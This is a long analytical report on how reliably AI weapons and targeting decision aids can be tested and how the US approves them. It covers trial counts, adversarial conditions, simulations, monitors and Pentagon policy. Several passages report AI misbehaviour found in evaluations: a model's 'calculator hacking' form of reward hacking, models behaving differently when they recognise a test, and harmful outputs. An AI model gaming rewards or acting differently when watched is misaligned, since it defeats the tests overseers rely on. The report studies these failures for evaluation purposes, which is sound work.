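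Stating a full prior is difficult, and an optimistic developer can hide a great deal in one. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method associated with researchers at City, University of London, asks for less. The engineer states a single belief, for example 90% confidence that the weapon fails no more than once in 10,000 trials. The assessor then assumes the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. If the requirement is a failure rate of no more than 1%, that prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1%, where a bad weapon is hardest to detect. After *n* flawless trials, the probability that the weapon meets the requirement is at least

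0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after 76 trials, about a quarter of the 299 that the sealed-box method requires. If the engineer's initial confidence is only 50%, it takes 296 trials, so the prior barely reduces the testing. If the initial confidence is 95%, it takes no trials, which is a concern when the developer supplies that number.

The engineer must also start with some confidence in a failure rate lower than the required one. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of no more than 1%, and the engineer is 90% confident that the system meets it but can say nothing more precise. The most pessimistic prior then puts 90% of the probability at 1% and 10% just above it. No number of flawless trials can distinguish two rates that close, so the guaranteed probability that the system meets the requirement stays at 90%.

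*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message sent to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, describes work that revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem by examining how much driving can add to the confidence engineers already had. This approach is more realistic because nobody builds a driverless car without first taking precautions. But according to the message, strong claims remain hard to prove. The Bayesian approach therefore reduces the number of trials needed only for those who already have good evidence of another kind. For a weapon, somebody other than the developer should judge the quality of that evidence before the trials begin.

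### What missile and drone tests can show

The number of trials a programme can afford depends mostly on whether each one destroys something expensive. The costs below are invented round figures that show how much the type of trial changes the number a $60 million testing budget can buy.

| Kind of trial | Assumed cost | Number of trials | Confidence bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live missile firing | $1 million | 60 | 4.9% per firing |
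| Reusable drone flight | $10,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 per flight |
| Labelled image | $10 | 6 million | 1 in 2 million per image |

A missile programme with this budget could not show a failure rate as low as 1%, which would take 299 firings and about $300 million. The 4.9% also covers only failures that could have occurred in the tests. If testers fire all 60 missiles at a lone target on an empty range, there is nothing else to hit, such as a bus, so the results provide no evidence about unintended engagements. Testers can avoid part of the cost by carrying the missile's seeker under an aircraft and recording what it would have attacked, without launching a missile.

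Software that examines ten images a second could get through 6 million in a week, so it falls under Butler and Finelli's exception for systems that testers can run quickly. But a low error rate per image can still mean a much higher rate per flight. If a drone examines 1,000 non-targets on each flight and wrongly accepts 1 in 2 million, it will accept a wrong object on about 1 flight in 2,000. The images also have to be independent. Six million video frames of the same 200 vehicles may provide little more evidence than 200 trials. Even independent images may not resemble what the weapon's sensors will record in a war.

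Under the 3/*p* rule, showing that a weapon would make no more than one wrong strike on average in a campaign takes about three times as many trials as the campaign has targets, with no failures. For the 13,000 targets of the 2026 Iran war, that is 39,000 trials, or $390 million at $10,000 a flight. A government willing to tolerate an average of ten wrong strikes would need 3,900 trials and $39 million, which a large defence ministry could easily afford.

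Direct testing can therefore show that a failure rate is below about 5% with live missile firings, or perhaps 1% in a very well-funded programme. With reusable drones, it can show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and possibly a few times lower. Recorded images could in principle support rates near one in a million per object, if testers can find enough independent ones. No kind of trial comes close to showing a rate of one in a billion per hour. If a ministry requires a missile to hit the wrong target no more than once in 13,000 engagements but pays for only 60 firings, even 60 firings without an error would show only that the rate is below about 5%, which is more than 600 times the required rate.

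## Why learned systems are harder to test, and what other evidence can show

The 3/*p* rule works only if the trials resemble the situations the weapon will meet, the weapon stays the same afterwards, its failures are independent, and somebody knows the right answer in each trial. No weapon meets these assumptions exactly. For a learned system in a war, all of them can be badly wrong at once, and running more trials would not make them true.

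### The enemy changes the conditions

A test score depends on the mix of cases. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that two language models can score nearly the same on a test made up mostly of easy questions even when they differ on hard ones. In a war, the enemy helps to choose the mix. Gadek (2024), in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, considers software that counts vehicles in satellite images of military bases. An enemy could mislead it without touching the software. It could paint the shapes of cars on a car park, which Gadek thinks might work for a few weeks before anyone noticed. If it knew when the satellite passed, it could also keep its aircraft under cover then.

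Suppose that thick smoke covers the target area in one of every 1,000 engagements, and that a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle in 0.5% of those cases and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.005, or 5 in a million. The enemy then learns to burn tyres beside its vehicles, so smoke is present in one of every 10 engagements. The failure rate rises a hundredfold, to 500 in a million, although the weapon handles smoke as well as before. In a campaign of 13,000 engagements, the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.065 to 6.5.

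The failure rate in smoke is still 0.5%, so a test report that lists a rate for each condition will stay useful for longer than one that gives only an average. The separate rates also show the worst case, which is one failure in 200 if every engagement takes place in smoke. That limit holds until the enemy finds something that makes the weapon fail more often than burning tyres do.

Testers can measure the failure rate in smoke with relatively few trials by making smoke. About 2,000 smoky trials would give this weapon an 80% chance of demonstrating a failure rate below 1% in smoke, which means below 10 in a million overall if smoke stays rare. Showing 10 in a million directly would take about 300,000 flawless trials. But the smaller test is enough only because the example assumes that the weapon never fails in clear air. Testers would have to show that too, which could take another 300,000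 trials.

Data collected in peacetime makes the problem worse. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* quotes the security scholar Jon Lindsay, who calls AI "an economic product of peace" because it relies on plentiful data and stable human judgements, which war disrupts. This is a little too strong, since war also produces data. Maven's suppliers used images from Ukraine to restore its accuracy there, although those images arrived after the system had begun to fail.

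### The system changes too

A retrained system is statistically a new system, so its earlier trials no longer support a claim about its failure rate. Suppose a drone's software has completed 3,000 flawless trials, enough to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and the supplier then retrains it to recognise a new enemy vehicle. Retraining can alter numbers throughout the network, so the software may now misidentify a vehicle it previously identified correctly. An army that replaced its model every month would need 100 flawless trials a day to re-establish the claim before the next replacement, and the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models makes such frequent replacement more likely.

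An update can also introduce a kind of failure that nobody was testing for. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, describe an example in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company's GPT-5.1 model introduced "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (earning a good score in training without doing the task as intended). A checklist written for the previous model would not have included it.

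After a software update, tests on recorded data are the easiest to repeat. Testers can rerun 30,000 labelled images overnight, but they cannot refly 3,000 drone flights that quickly. The supplier must not have trained the new version on those images, or the software may have learned the answers. An army could instead refuse all updates during a campaign. Its evidence about the software would remain valid, but the enemy would have longer to study an unchanging system.

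### Failures cluster

Learned systems often fail repeatedly on the same kind of input. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave language models school arithmetic problems, changing the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, made about 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, and it rarely made errors with other fractions. Asked for two sevenths of 84, it answered 12 instead of 24.

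The researchers also ran each problem several times and took the majority answer. This removed random errors, but the model kept getting the 2/7 problems wrong. A drone that checks the same lorry five times with the same software may likewise make the same mistake five times. If the cause is an unusual paint scheme that no test image included, the test would have missed most of the failures, and every drone in the fleet would share the weakness.

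Buying from two suppliers may help less than it appears to. Gadek explains that developers usually start from large networks that somebody else has trained, because this is cheaper and nearly always gives better results. Two competing systems could therefore inherit the same blind spots, and it is unclear what those are.

An average accuracy figure does not show whether a system fails on the same images every time or at random. Suppose a system classifies 97% of images correctly on average. If it always fails on the same 3%, it classifies the other 97% correctly however often it is run. If it has a 3% chance of failing on any image each time it is run, it classifies only about 89% of images correctly four times in a row. Running it again on the same image would help with random errors but not with consistent ones.

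*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between average and consistent performance in leading models. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in groups of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly across repeated tries, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

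Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so 86% is not a typical success rate. The models were also general-purpose ones rather than target recognisers, but armies now use such models in decision aids. An official who saw only the 97% would have a poor idea of how many questions such a model gets right every time.

Small changes in wording have a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that, on a standard set of school mathematics problems, the median model got at least one rewording wrong for 18% of the problems it had originally answered correctly, and the worst model did so for 82%. An analyst who phrases a question to a decision aid slightly differently from the testers could therefore get a wrong answer, even if the tool answered the testers' version correctly.

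### Somebody has to know the right answer

Before testers can score target-recognition software, people have to label the images. According to Gadek, labelers need written instructions on what to mark and how to handle a half-hidden vehicle, and several of them should label each image so that someone can check how well they agree.

Labelling errors limit how low a failure rate the test can measure. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a million test images contain about 1,000 wrong labels, and a system that fails on only 10 of those million images would appear to fail on about 1,010. Testers can feasibly recheck every image on which the system and the label disagree, but they would still miss cases where both are wrong, as with the school at Minab.

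Testers often use another AI model to judge a language model's answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that these judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge fails to notice.

### Simulations that search for failures

Engineers can find rare failures faster by making the dangerous situations common in a simulation and then correcting for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure for driverless cars. Engineers start with data on how people normally drive, create a simulation with more aggressive drivers, count the crashes, and give each crash less weight the more the simulation exaggerated the situation that led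 to it. The estimated failure rate over *N* simulated cases is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the cases *x* that end in failure

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the situation in real life and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation.

In the smoke example, testers could run 2,000 simulated engagements with smoke in half of them, and would expect 5 failures in the 1,000 smoky ones. Smoke is 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 5/500 divided by 2,000, which is the correct 5 in a million. If testers left smoke at its natural frequency, 2,000 engagements would produce an average of 0.01 failures, so they would almost certainly see none.

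*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two versions of the method found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing had found none. Kim and colleagues used a similar approach to cut the number of test runs by a factor of up to 156. They could then show that, among models that all scored above 99.9%, one failed up to 2.4 times as often as another.

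In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a copy of a language model so that it produced a rare output more often, then reweighted the results to estimate how often the original would produce it. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of output, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for outputs rarer than 1 in 10 million. With only 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, about 95% of estimates for such outputs fell within a factor of 16 of the true value.

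This does not refute Butler and Finelli's argument that nobody can test for a failure rate of one in a billion. Yang and colleagues used small models, one fixed input at a time, and outputs that a computer could check automatically. Most importantly, they knew *p*(*x*), because a language model supplies the exact probability of each of its own outputs, whereas nobody knows the probability of smoke in next year's war. If testers enter 1 in 1,000 and the enemy makes it 1 in 10, their estimate of how often smoke causes a failure will be a hundred times too low, however many simulations they run. The estimate will also omit any failure that the simulator cannot reproduce, such as one caused by an unfamiliar decoy.

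Defence ministries may have to test a model without being allowed to see inside it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often such a model produces rare, extreme behaviour. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, varies them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The researchers tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model gave excessively long answers. But the result depends on which random prompts the method starts from, and the researchers present their figures as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A ministry could use such figures to compare two suppliers' models,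 but not to predict the number of wrong strikes.

### Proofs about networks

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network has a property for every input in a given range, which no amount of testing on samples can do. An engineer states the property, and a program either proves it or finds an input that breaks it. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, made up of 45 small networks with 300 artificial neurons each. They proved that most of the networks would never advise that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

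Those networks had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, while an image has at least thousands. Proof methods for real-world systems remain limited in scale and in the properties they can express, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). For image recognition, researchers have settled for a weaker guarantee that rests partly on statistics. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues could guarantee, with high confidence, that a classifier would still classify 71% of the images in a standard collection correctly after any change to the pixels within a small limit. Smoke, or a tarpaulin over a lorry, would far exceed that limit.

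It will still be hard to state what to prove, even though faster computers may make it possible to verify larger networks and AI is now very good at producing proofs. An engineer can write "another aircraft is straight ahead" as a condition on five numbers, but nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a school bus. With such a formula, the army would not need a learned system to recognise one. Proofs are therefore more useful for the parts around the recogniser, such as the software that keeps a drone inside its boundary.

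### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A language model may give a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts at the same question. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on a set of harmful requests. The model's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each one, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

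In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such small probabilities to predict what will happen in much wider use. They estimate the probability that each test question draws out the bad behaviour, take the ten highest, and fit a line relating them to the number of questions. They then extend the line to larger numbers of questions, for example using tests with 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000. For questions about making dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

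That is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, but in a campaign the size of the Iran war, a tenfold error is the difference between one wrong strike and ten. Jones and colleagues also assume that the later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and they note that adversaries may adapt.

Rewording a question can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question in a way not designed to trick Phi-4, the estimate rose to 19%. A forecast of harmful answers could be far too low if the test questions did not include that wording or one like it.

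Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have come closest to checking such forecasts against real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, mostly to within a factor of two to five. Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and replaying real conversations made them much less likely to recognise this.

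Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and with a perfect replica the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could improve the forecasts a lot. However, assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one was about as accurate on average as the simulation, because many of the rates had hardly changed. The simulation did better for the rates that had changed most, which are those a safety official most needs to know.

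An army could do the same with its own records, running past targeting decisions through the next version of its software. This is probably the most useful of these methods for a decision aid already in service. It is much less useful in the first week of a new war, when the recorded decisions are about a different enemy in a different place.

### Monitors that abort or hand over

A run-time monitor checks a system while it operates and intervenes when something looks wrong. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a monitor that takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is possible because the monitor's task is much simpler than the pilot's. It has to compare the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain.

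There is no such short cut for recognising a wrong target. If a monitor could reliably tell that the vehicle ahead was a bus, it would be a better target recogniser than the system it was checking, and the army should use it to identify targets instead. A monitor can still detect that an image looks unlike the training data, that two sensors disagree, or that there is smoke. If it aborted 90% of the engagements that would otherwise go wrong in smoke, the failure rate in the example would fall from 500 in a million to 50.

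Showing that the monitor catches 90% of failures takes many trials, because the weapon fails in only 5 of every 1,000 smoky trials. Collecting 50 failures would take about 10,000 such trials. Simulation can produce failures faster, but they are useful evidence only if they resemble real ones.

The monitor must then trigger a response, such as aborting or handing control to a person. Aborting works well for a loitering drone that can fly off and crash in an empty field, but for a ship's gun facing a real missile, holding fire may be the worst choice available. Handing control to a person is often worse than it sounds. Schraagen explains that people who have been out of the loop for a long time lose the skill to take over, and that better automation leaves them less able to step in when it fails. The Patriot crews who had a minute to judge an alarm were at least already at their consoles, which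 a person taking over may not be. A handover should therefore count as a safeguard only if testers have measured how often people respond correctly in the time they will have.

### Narrow limits on time, place and target

Schraagen uses the term "bounded autonomy" for weapons that choose targets only within limits people have set. His examples include Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that have defended warships against incoming missiles for decades without using AI. An operator switches them on and sets limits, such as the speed and angle of approach. The guns then find, track and fire at anything within those limits, while people supervise and can shut them down.

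Such limits give the weapon fewer chances to fail, even if its software is no better at telling objects apart. If a weapon wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it examines, and its search area contains 2,000 of them, it has about an 18% chance of attacking at least one. In an area with 20, the chance is 0.2%. The army can check the size of the area on a map without knowing anything about the network.

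The long service of the ships' guns is the best evidence that this approach works, but Schraagen notes that the guns will also destroy a friendly aircraft that fits the criteria. Limits also exclude natural hazards much better than hostile ones. A commander can forbid launches in snow, but cannot stop the enemy from burning tyres after the launch. An enemy who jams satellite navigation may even make the geographic boundary ineffective, unless the weapon has another way to tell where it is. Each restriction also makes the weapon less useful, so commanders will want to relax the restrictions in a desperate battle, when the test results are least likely to apply.

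### Safety cases for learned systems

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a single argument. In 2021 researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for writing the part that covers a learned component. The developer has to justify the safety requirements, the data, the training, the tests and the way the component fits into the larger system. For a weapon, somebody would have to write down the claim that smoke occurs in at most one engagement in 10 and say where the figure came from. When intelligence officers later reported burning tyres in every village, it would be clear that this part of the argument had failed.

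Waymo probably has the most successful safety case for a learned system, judging by the company's crash figures. Britain's armed forces have had a much worse experience with safety cases. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 partly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

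A safety case that depends on several claims can also seem stronger than it is. Suppose it depends on four, about how often smoke occurs, how often the system fails in it, the monitor and the boundary, and the assessor is 95% confident of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. The assessor should state that combined figure.

### Whether all this is enough

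The best argument that these methods suffice is that engineers can combine them to reach failure rates that no single test could show. Suppose testers establish that a drone fails in less than 1% of smoky engagements, and planners assume that the enemy will create smoke in one engagement in 10. Failures in smoke would then occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. If a monitor with a different sensor stops nine in ten of those failures, the rate falls below 1 in 10,000. Each step needs thousands of trials rather than millions, and the boundary and timer limit the damage if an estimate is wrong. The nuclear engineers did much the same with their two strong links.

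However, the calculation covers only the hazards that someone has listed, and a competent enemy will look for one that isn't listed. The same people often choose the test images, build the simulator and design the monitor, so a hazard they didn't imagine will be missing from all three. The multiplication also assumes that the monitor's failures are independent of the weapon's. If half of the weapon's failures come from a blind spot that the monitor shares, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest, it catches 45% overall, and the failure rate is about 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 10,000. Any update may change the figures. The published successes involve arithmetic problems, chatbots, trucks and small networks, not weapons under attack.

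Each argument is right at some levels of reliability and in some places. The table gives a rough judgement for a reusable drone, assuming the ministry pays for several thousand trials and repeats the important ones after each update.

| Wrong engagements | Cleared area of sea, where aborting is safe | City, with an enemy who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Credible | Credible, if a hostile team helps to design the trials |
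| 1 in 1,000 | Credible | Credible only briefly, until the enemy's tactics change |
| 1 in 10,000 | Credible with a separately tested safeguard | Not credible |
| 1 in a million or rarer | Not credible for the whole weapon | Not credible |

Very low failure rates can still be credible for a single part, such as a timer, or for one exactly defined output of a language model. At sea, the argument that a drone is reliable depends largely on the boundary, because there are few wrong objects to hit. In a city, it depends almost entirely on the recogniser, the part testers understand least. At the start of a campaign in a city, a ministry might be able to show that the drone would make no more than ten wrong strikes in 13,000, but the ministry would have to show this again within weeks. If the government would tolerate only one wrong strike in 13,000, nothing published so far would let the ministry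 show that the drone met that limit.

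## How weapons and decision aids are approved in practice

In the United States, no single official decides whether a weapon is reliable enough to use. Suppose the US Army wants a loitering drone that searches an area for enemy vehicles and attacks them without further human action. Under the rules as they stood in early December 2026, these people would make the decisions:

| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
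|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The Army | What the drone must do, and how well |
| Permission to develop | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether the design and the test plans are good enough |
| Testing | The manufacturer and the Army, then the Army's test command | How well the drone performs |
| Risk acceptance | An official whose rank depends on the size of the risk | Whether to accept the remaining safety risk |
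| Permission to field | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Whether the drone may enter service |
| Use | The combatant commander, who runs operations in a region | Where, when and against what to launch it |

All of them could do their jobs properly without anyone writing down how often the drone may attack the wrong vehicle.

### Who writes the requirement

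Until 2025, the Army would have drafted the drone's requirements, including thresholds like those in Hall's sketch. If the programme was important enough, a council of senior officers from all the services would then have validated them. Critics had long complained that this joint process was slow, and in August 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to abolish it. Each service now approves its own requirements. The council ranks the most pressing problems that the services share, and a new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman, directs money to solving them.

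The Army therefore both wants the drone and decides how good it has to be. Its officers know the battlefield better than a committee in Washington does, but a lax threshold would get them the drone sooner. The old process may not have given much protection either, since the council's members were also customers and didn't have to set a limit on wrong strikes.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It comes closest to a number when it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive contains no such threshold, and none appears to be public.

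The same under secretary must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of the weapon that is not AI. For the AI, the under secretary must work out testable requirements for the Pentagon's ethical principles. Reliability is one of those principles, so the requirements could limit how often the drone may mistake a tractor for a tank, but the directive does not mandate such a limit.

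### Who tests

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes two main stages of testing. Contractors and government testers first look for faults in the design. Government testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions before full production begins. For the most expensive programmes, the law requires a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to approve the plans for this second stage. A cheap drone may not need this approval unless the office chooses to oversee it.

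The directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous weapon, whoever oversees it. Testers must show that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so the Army would have to test its drone against people who burn tyres and build decoys.

It is less clear how much evidence is enough. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing to "ensure" that a weapon functioned as anticipated. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a learned system will behave in a war, but it does not specify a confidence level. An Army test team could claim sufficient confidence after 60 flawless firings, which are far too few to show a failure rate below 1%.

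The revision also changed the rule on updates. The 2012 version required further testing of any change made after the main operational tests, including a check that the new software had not damaged critical safety features. The 2023 version keeps that check but requires only "appropriate" testing of changes, as the operational test office directs. That office therefore partly decides how much testing a retrained drone gets.

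In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. This left it with 46 people, about half its previous number. In a November 2025 memorandum on buying weapons faster, he also told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own test organisations, so the drone would still be tested. The cuts mainly weaken the outside check on those tests, which matters most when the service that ran them also wants the weapon.

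### The senior review

The three officials review the drone twice. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended, that it accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that the Army has a realistic test plan. The 2012 version had no separate item on non-targets. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the controls, and confirm that lawyers have completed a legal review. They also check that somebody will monitor the drone for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

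Michael Horowitz, whose surveys on autonomous weapons were discussed earlier, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when the revision came out. He called the revision "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each target. If an officer studies recent images of an enemy tank park, sees no civilians nearby and launches the drone into that area for 20 minutes, the officer has exercised judgement over the use of force, even though the drone picks which tank to attack.

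The Pentagon has good reason to keep the phrase flexible, because a ship's gun crew has seconds to respond to a missile, while the drone's operators may have hours. But the directive does not tie the level of judgement to the weapon's failure rate. A weapon that attacks the wrong object once in 100 engagements should presumably need closer control than one that does so once in 10,000, though reviewers can choose whether to require it.

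The three officials also have no reliability figure to compare with the test results. They must verify that testing has assessed the drone's reliability in realistic conditions, consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. Read on its own, this requirement could be met even if thorough testing found the drone unreliable. Other provisions require the Army to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon. They could approve one drone and reject a more reliable one the following year, and the public would have no way to know.

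The officials could record the rate they accepted for the drone they were reviewing, even if no single rate would suit every weapon.

### Exemptions and waivers

Many weapons do not need the three officials' approval. The directive exempts weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It also exempts weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The 2023 revision extended this last exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

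Exempting a supervised weapon that defends a ship is sensible, given the long record of the ships' guns. But a Patriot battery in automatic mode also appears to qualify, because aircraft count as objects even when people are inside them. The crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 used the kind of weapon that would not need senior review today.

An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's rules on testing and human judgement. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require someone to document why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A combatant commander may not use it outside the exemption without the officials' approval. For example, if the Navy built an exempt gun to defend a patrol boat, a commander would need that approval before using it to seek out targets ashore.

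Updates can also go unreviewed. A new version of an approved weapon needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials considered. A retrained target recogniser is statistically a new system, but the Army could argue that it does not substantially differ from the old one. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on such questions if the Army asks.

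The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version drops this exception, but the services' duties to conduct legal reviews and tests are set out elsewhere in the directive, where the waiver does not apply. On the better reading, the services must still do this work under a waiver, but the three officials no longer check that they have done it.

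The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of these waivers. This makes routine use harder, because a committee that received a dozen notices in a year would want to know why. The requirement does not let the committee block a waiver, and the public may never learn that one was issued.

### Decision aids

Suppose the Army instead buys a decision aid that ranks the vehicles in drone images for an officer, who orders the strikes. If the Pentagon does not classify the software as a weapon system, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. The 2023 revision added an explicit exclusion for autonomous systems that are not weapons. If the Pentagon treats the software as part of a weapon, the weapon is "semi-autonomous", a category that expressly includes weapons that find, cue and prioritise targets, as long as an operator selects which ones to engage. The weapon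 must then meet the testing rules but does not need the senior review.

The directive therefore gives the most scrutiny to weapons that fire by themselves, even if the Army would use only a few of them in a desert. On this reading, the software that helped plan thousands of strikes on Iran needed no approval from the three officials. It is exempt because a person approves each strike, so the safety of the exemption depends on how many of the software's errors that person catches. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon must at least verify that operators can understand its controls and limits, but nobody has to verify for the three officials that an analyst with a list of 200 targets will notice if one is a school.

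*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. The case for this is strong, because the software can determine who dies as surely as a missile's seeker can. But it is hard to decide where the chain ends, since almost any sensor or database might feed it, as Sari warned about the UN's definition. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, which would include Maven but exclude radars.

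Just Security calls only for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, arguing that officials routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Clearer terms would help, but decision aids would not come under senior review if the new definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still exempted them.

### The 2026 strategy and the president's order

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aimed to make the military "AI-first". It set the 30-day target for adopting new frontier models and created a Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not law, so the board could perhaps claim the power to waive its requirements, although the directive reserves waivers of the senior review to the deputy secretary. The board's power probably matters most for decision aids, because their testing rules are mostly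 policy and waiving one might not trigger the duty to notify Congress.

The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name since 2021 for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A model can meet this definition and still misidentify targets, for example by mistaking a school for a barracks.

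On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The White House wanted the update to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. The order did not require a failure rate or mention decision aids. It also revoked the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, whose accompanying framework had required agencies to assess and test high-impact uses.

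The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. A brief search in early December found no published revision, though one may exist. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they should know about any revision even if it has not been published. NSPM-11 also provided for a classified annex, which could hold some of the detail.

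Two other parts of the order may matter more for decision aids. One called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, also due by 3 September. The other required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit, by 3 October, standard methods for testing AI. A standard method could require every supplier to report false flags per hour of searching, so officials could compare products. But the order lets officials decide whether to publish the methods, and unpublished methods would not help outsiders judge a supplier's claims.

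### What the Autonomous Warfare Command will approve

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare and to work with industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

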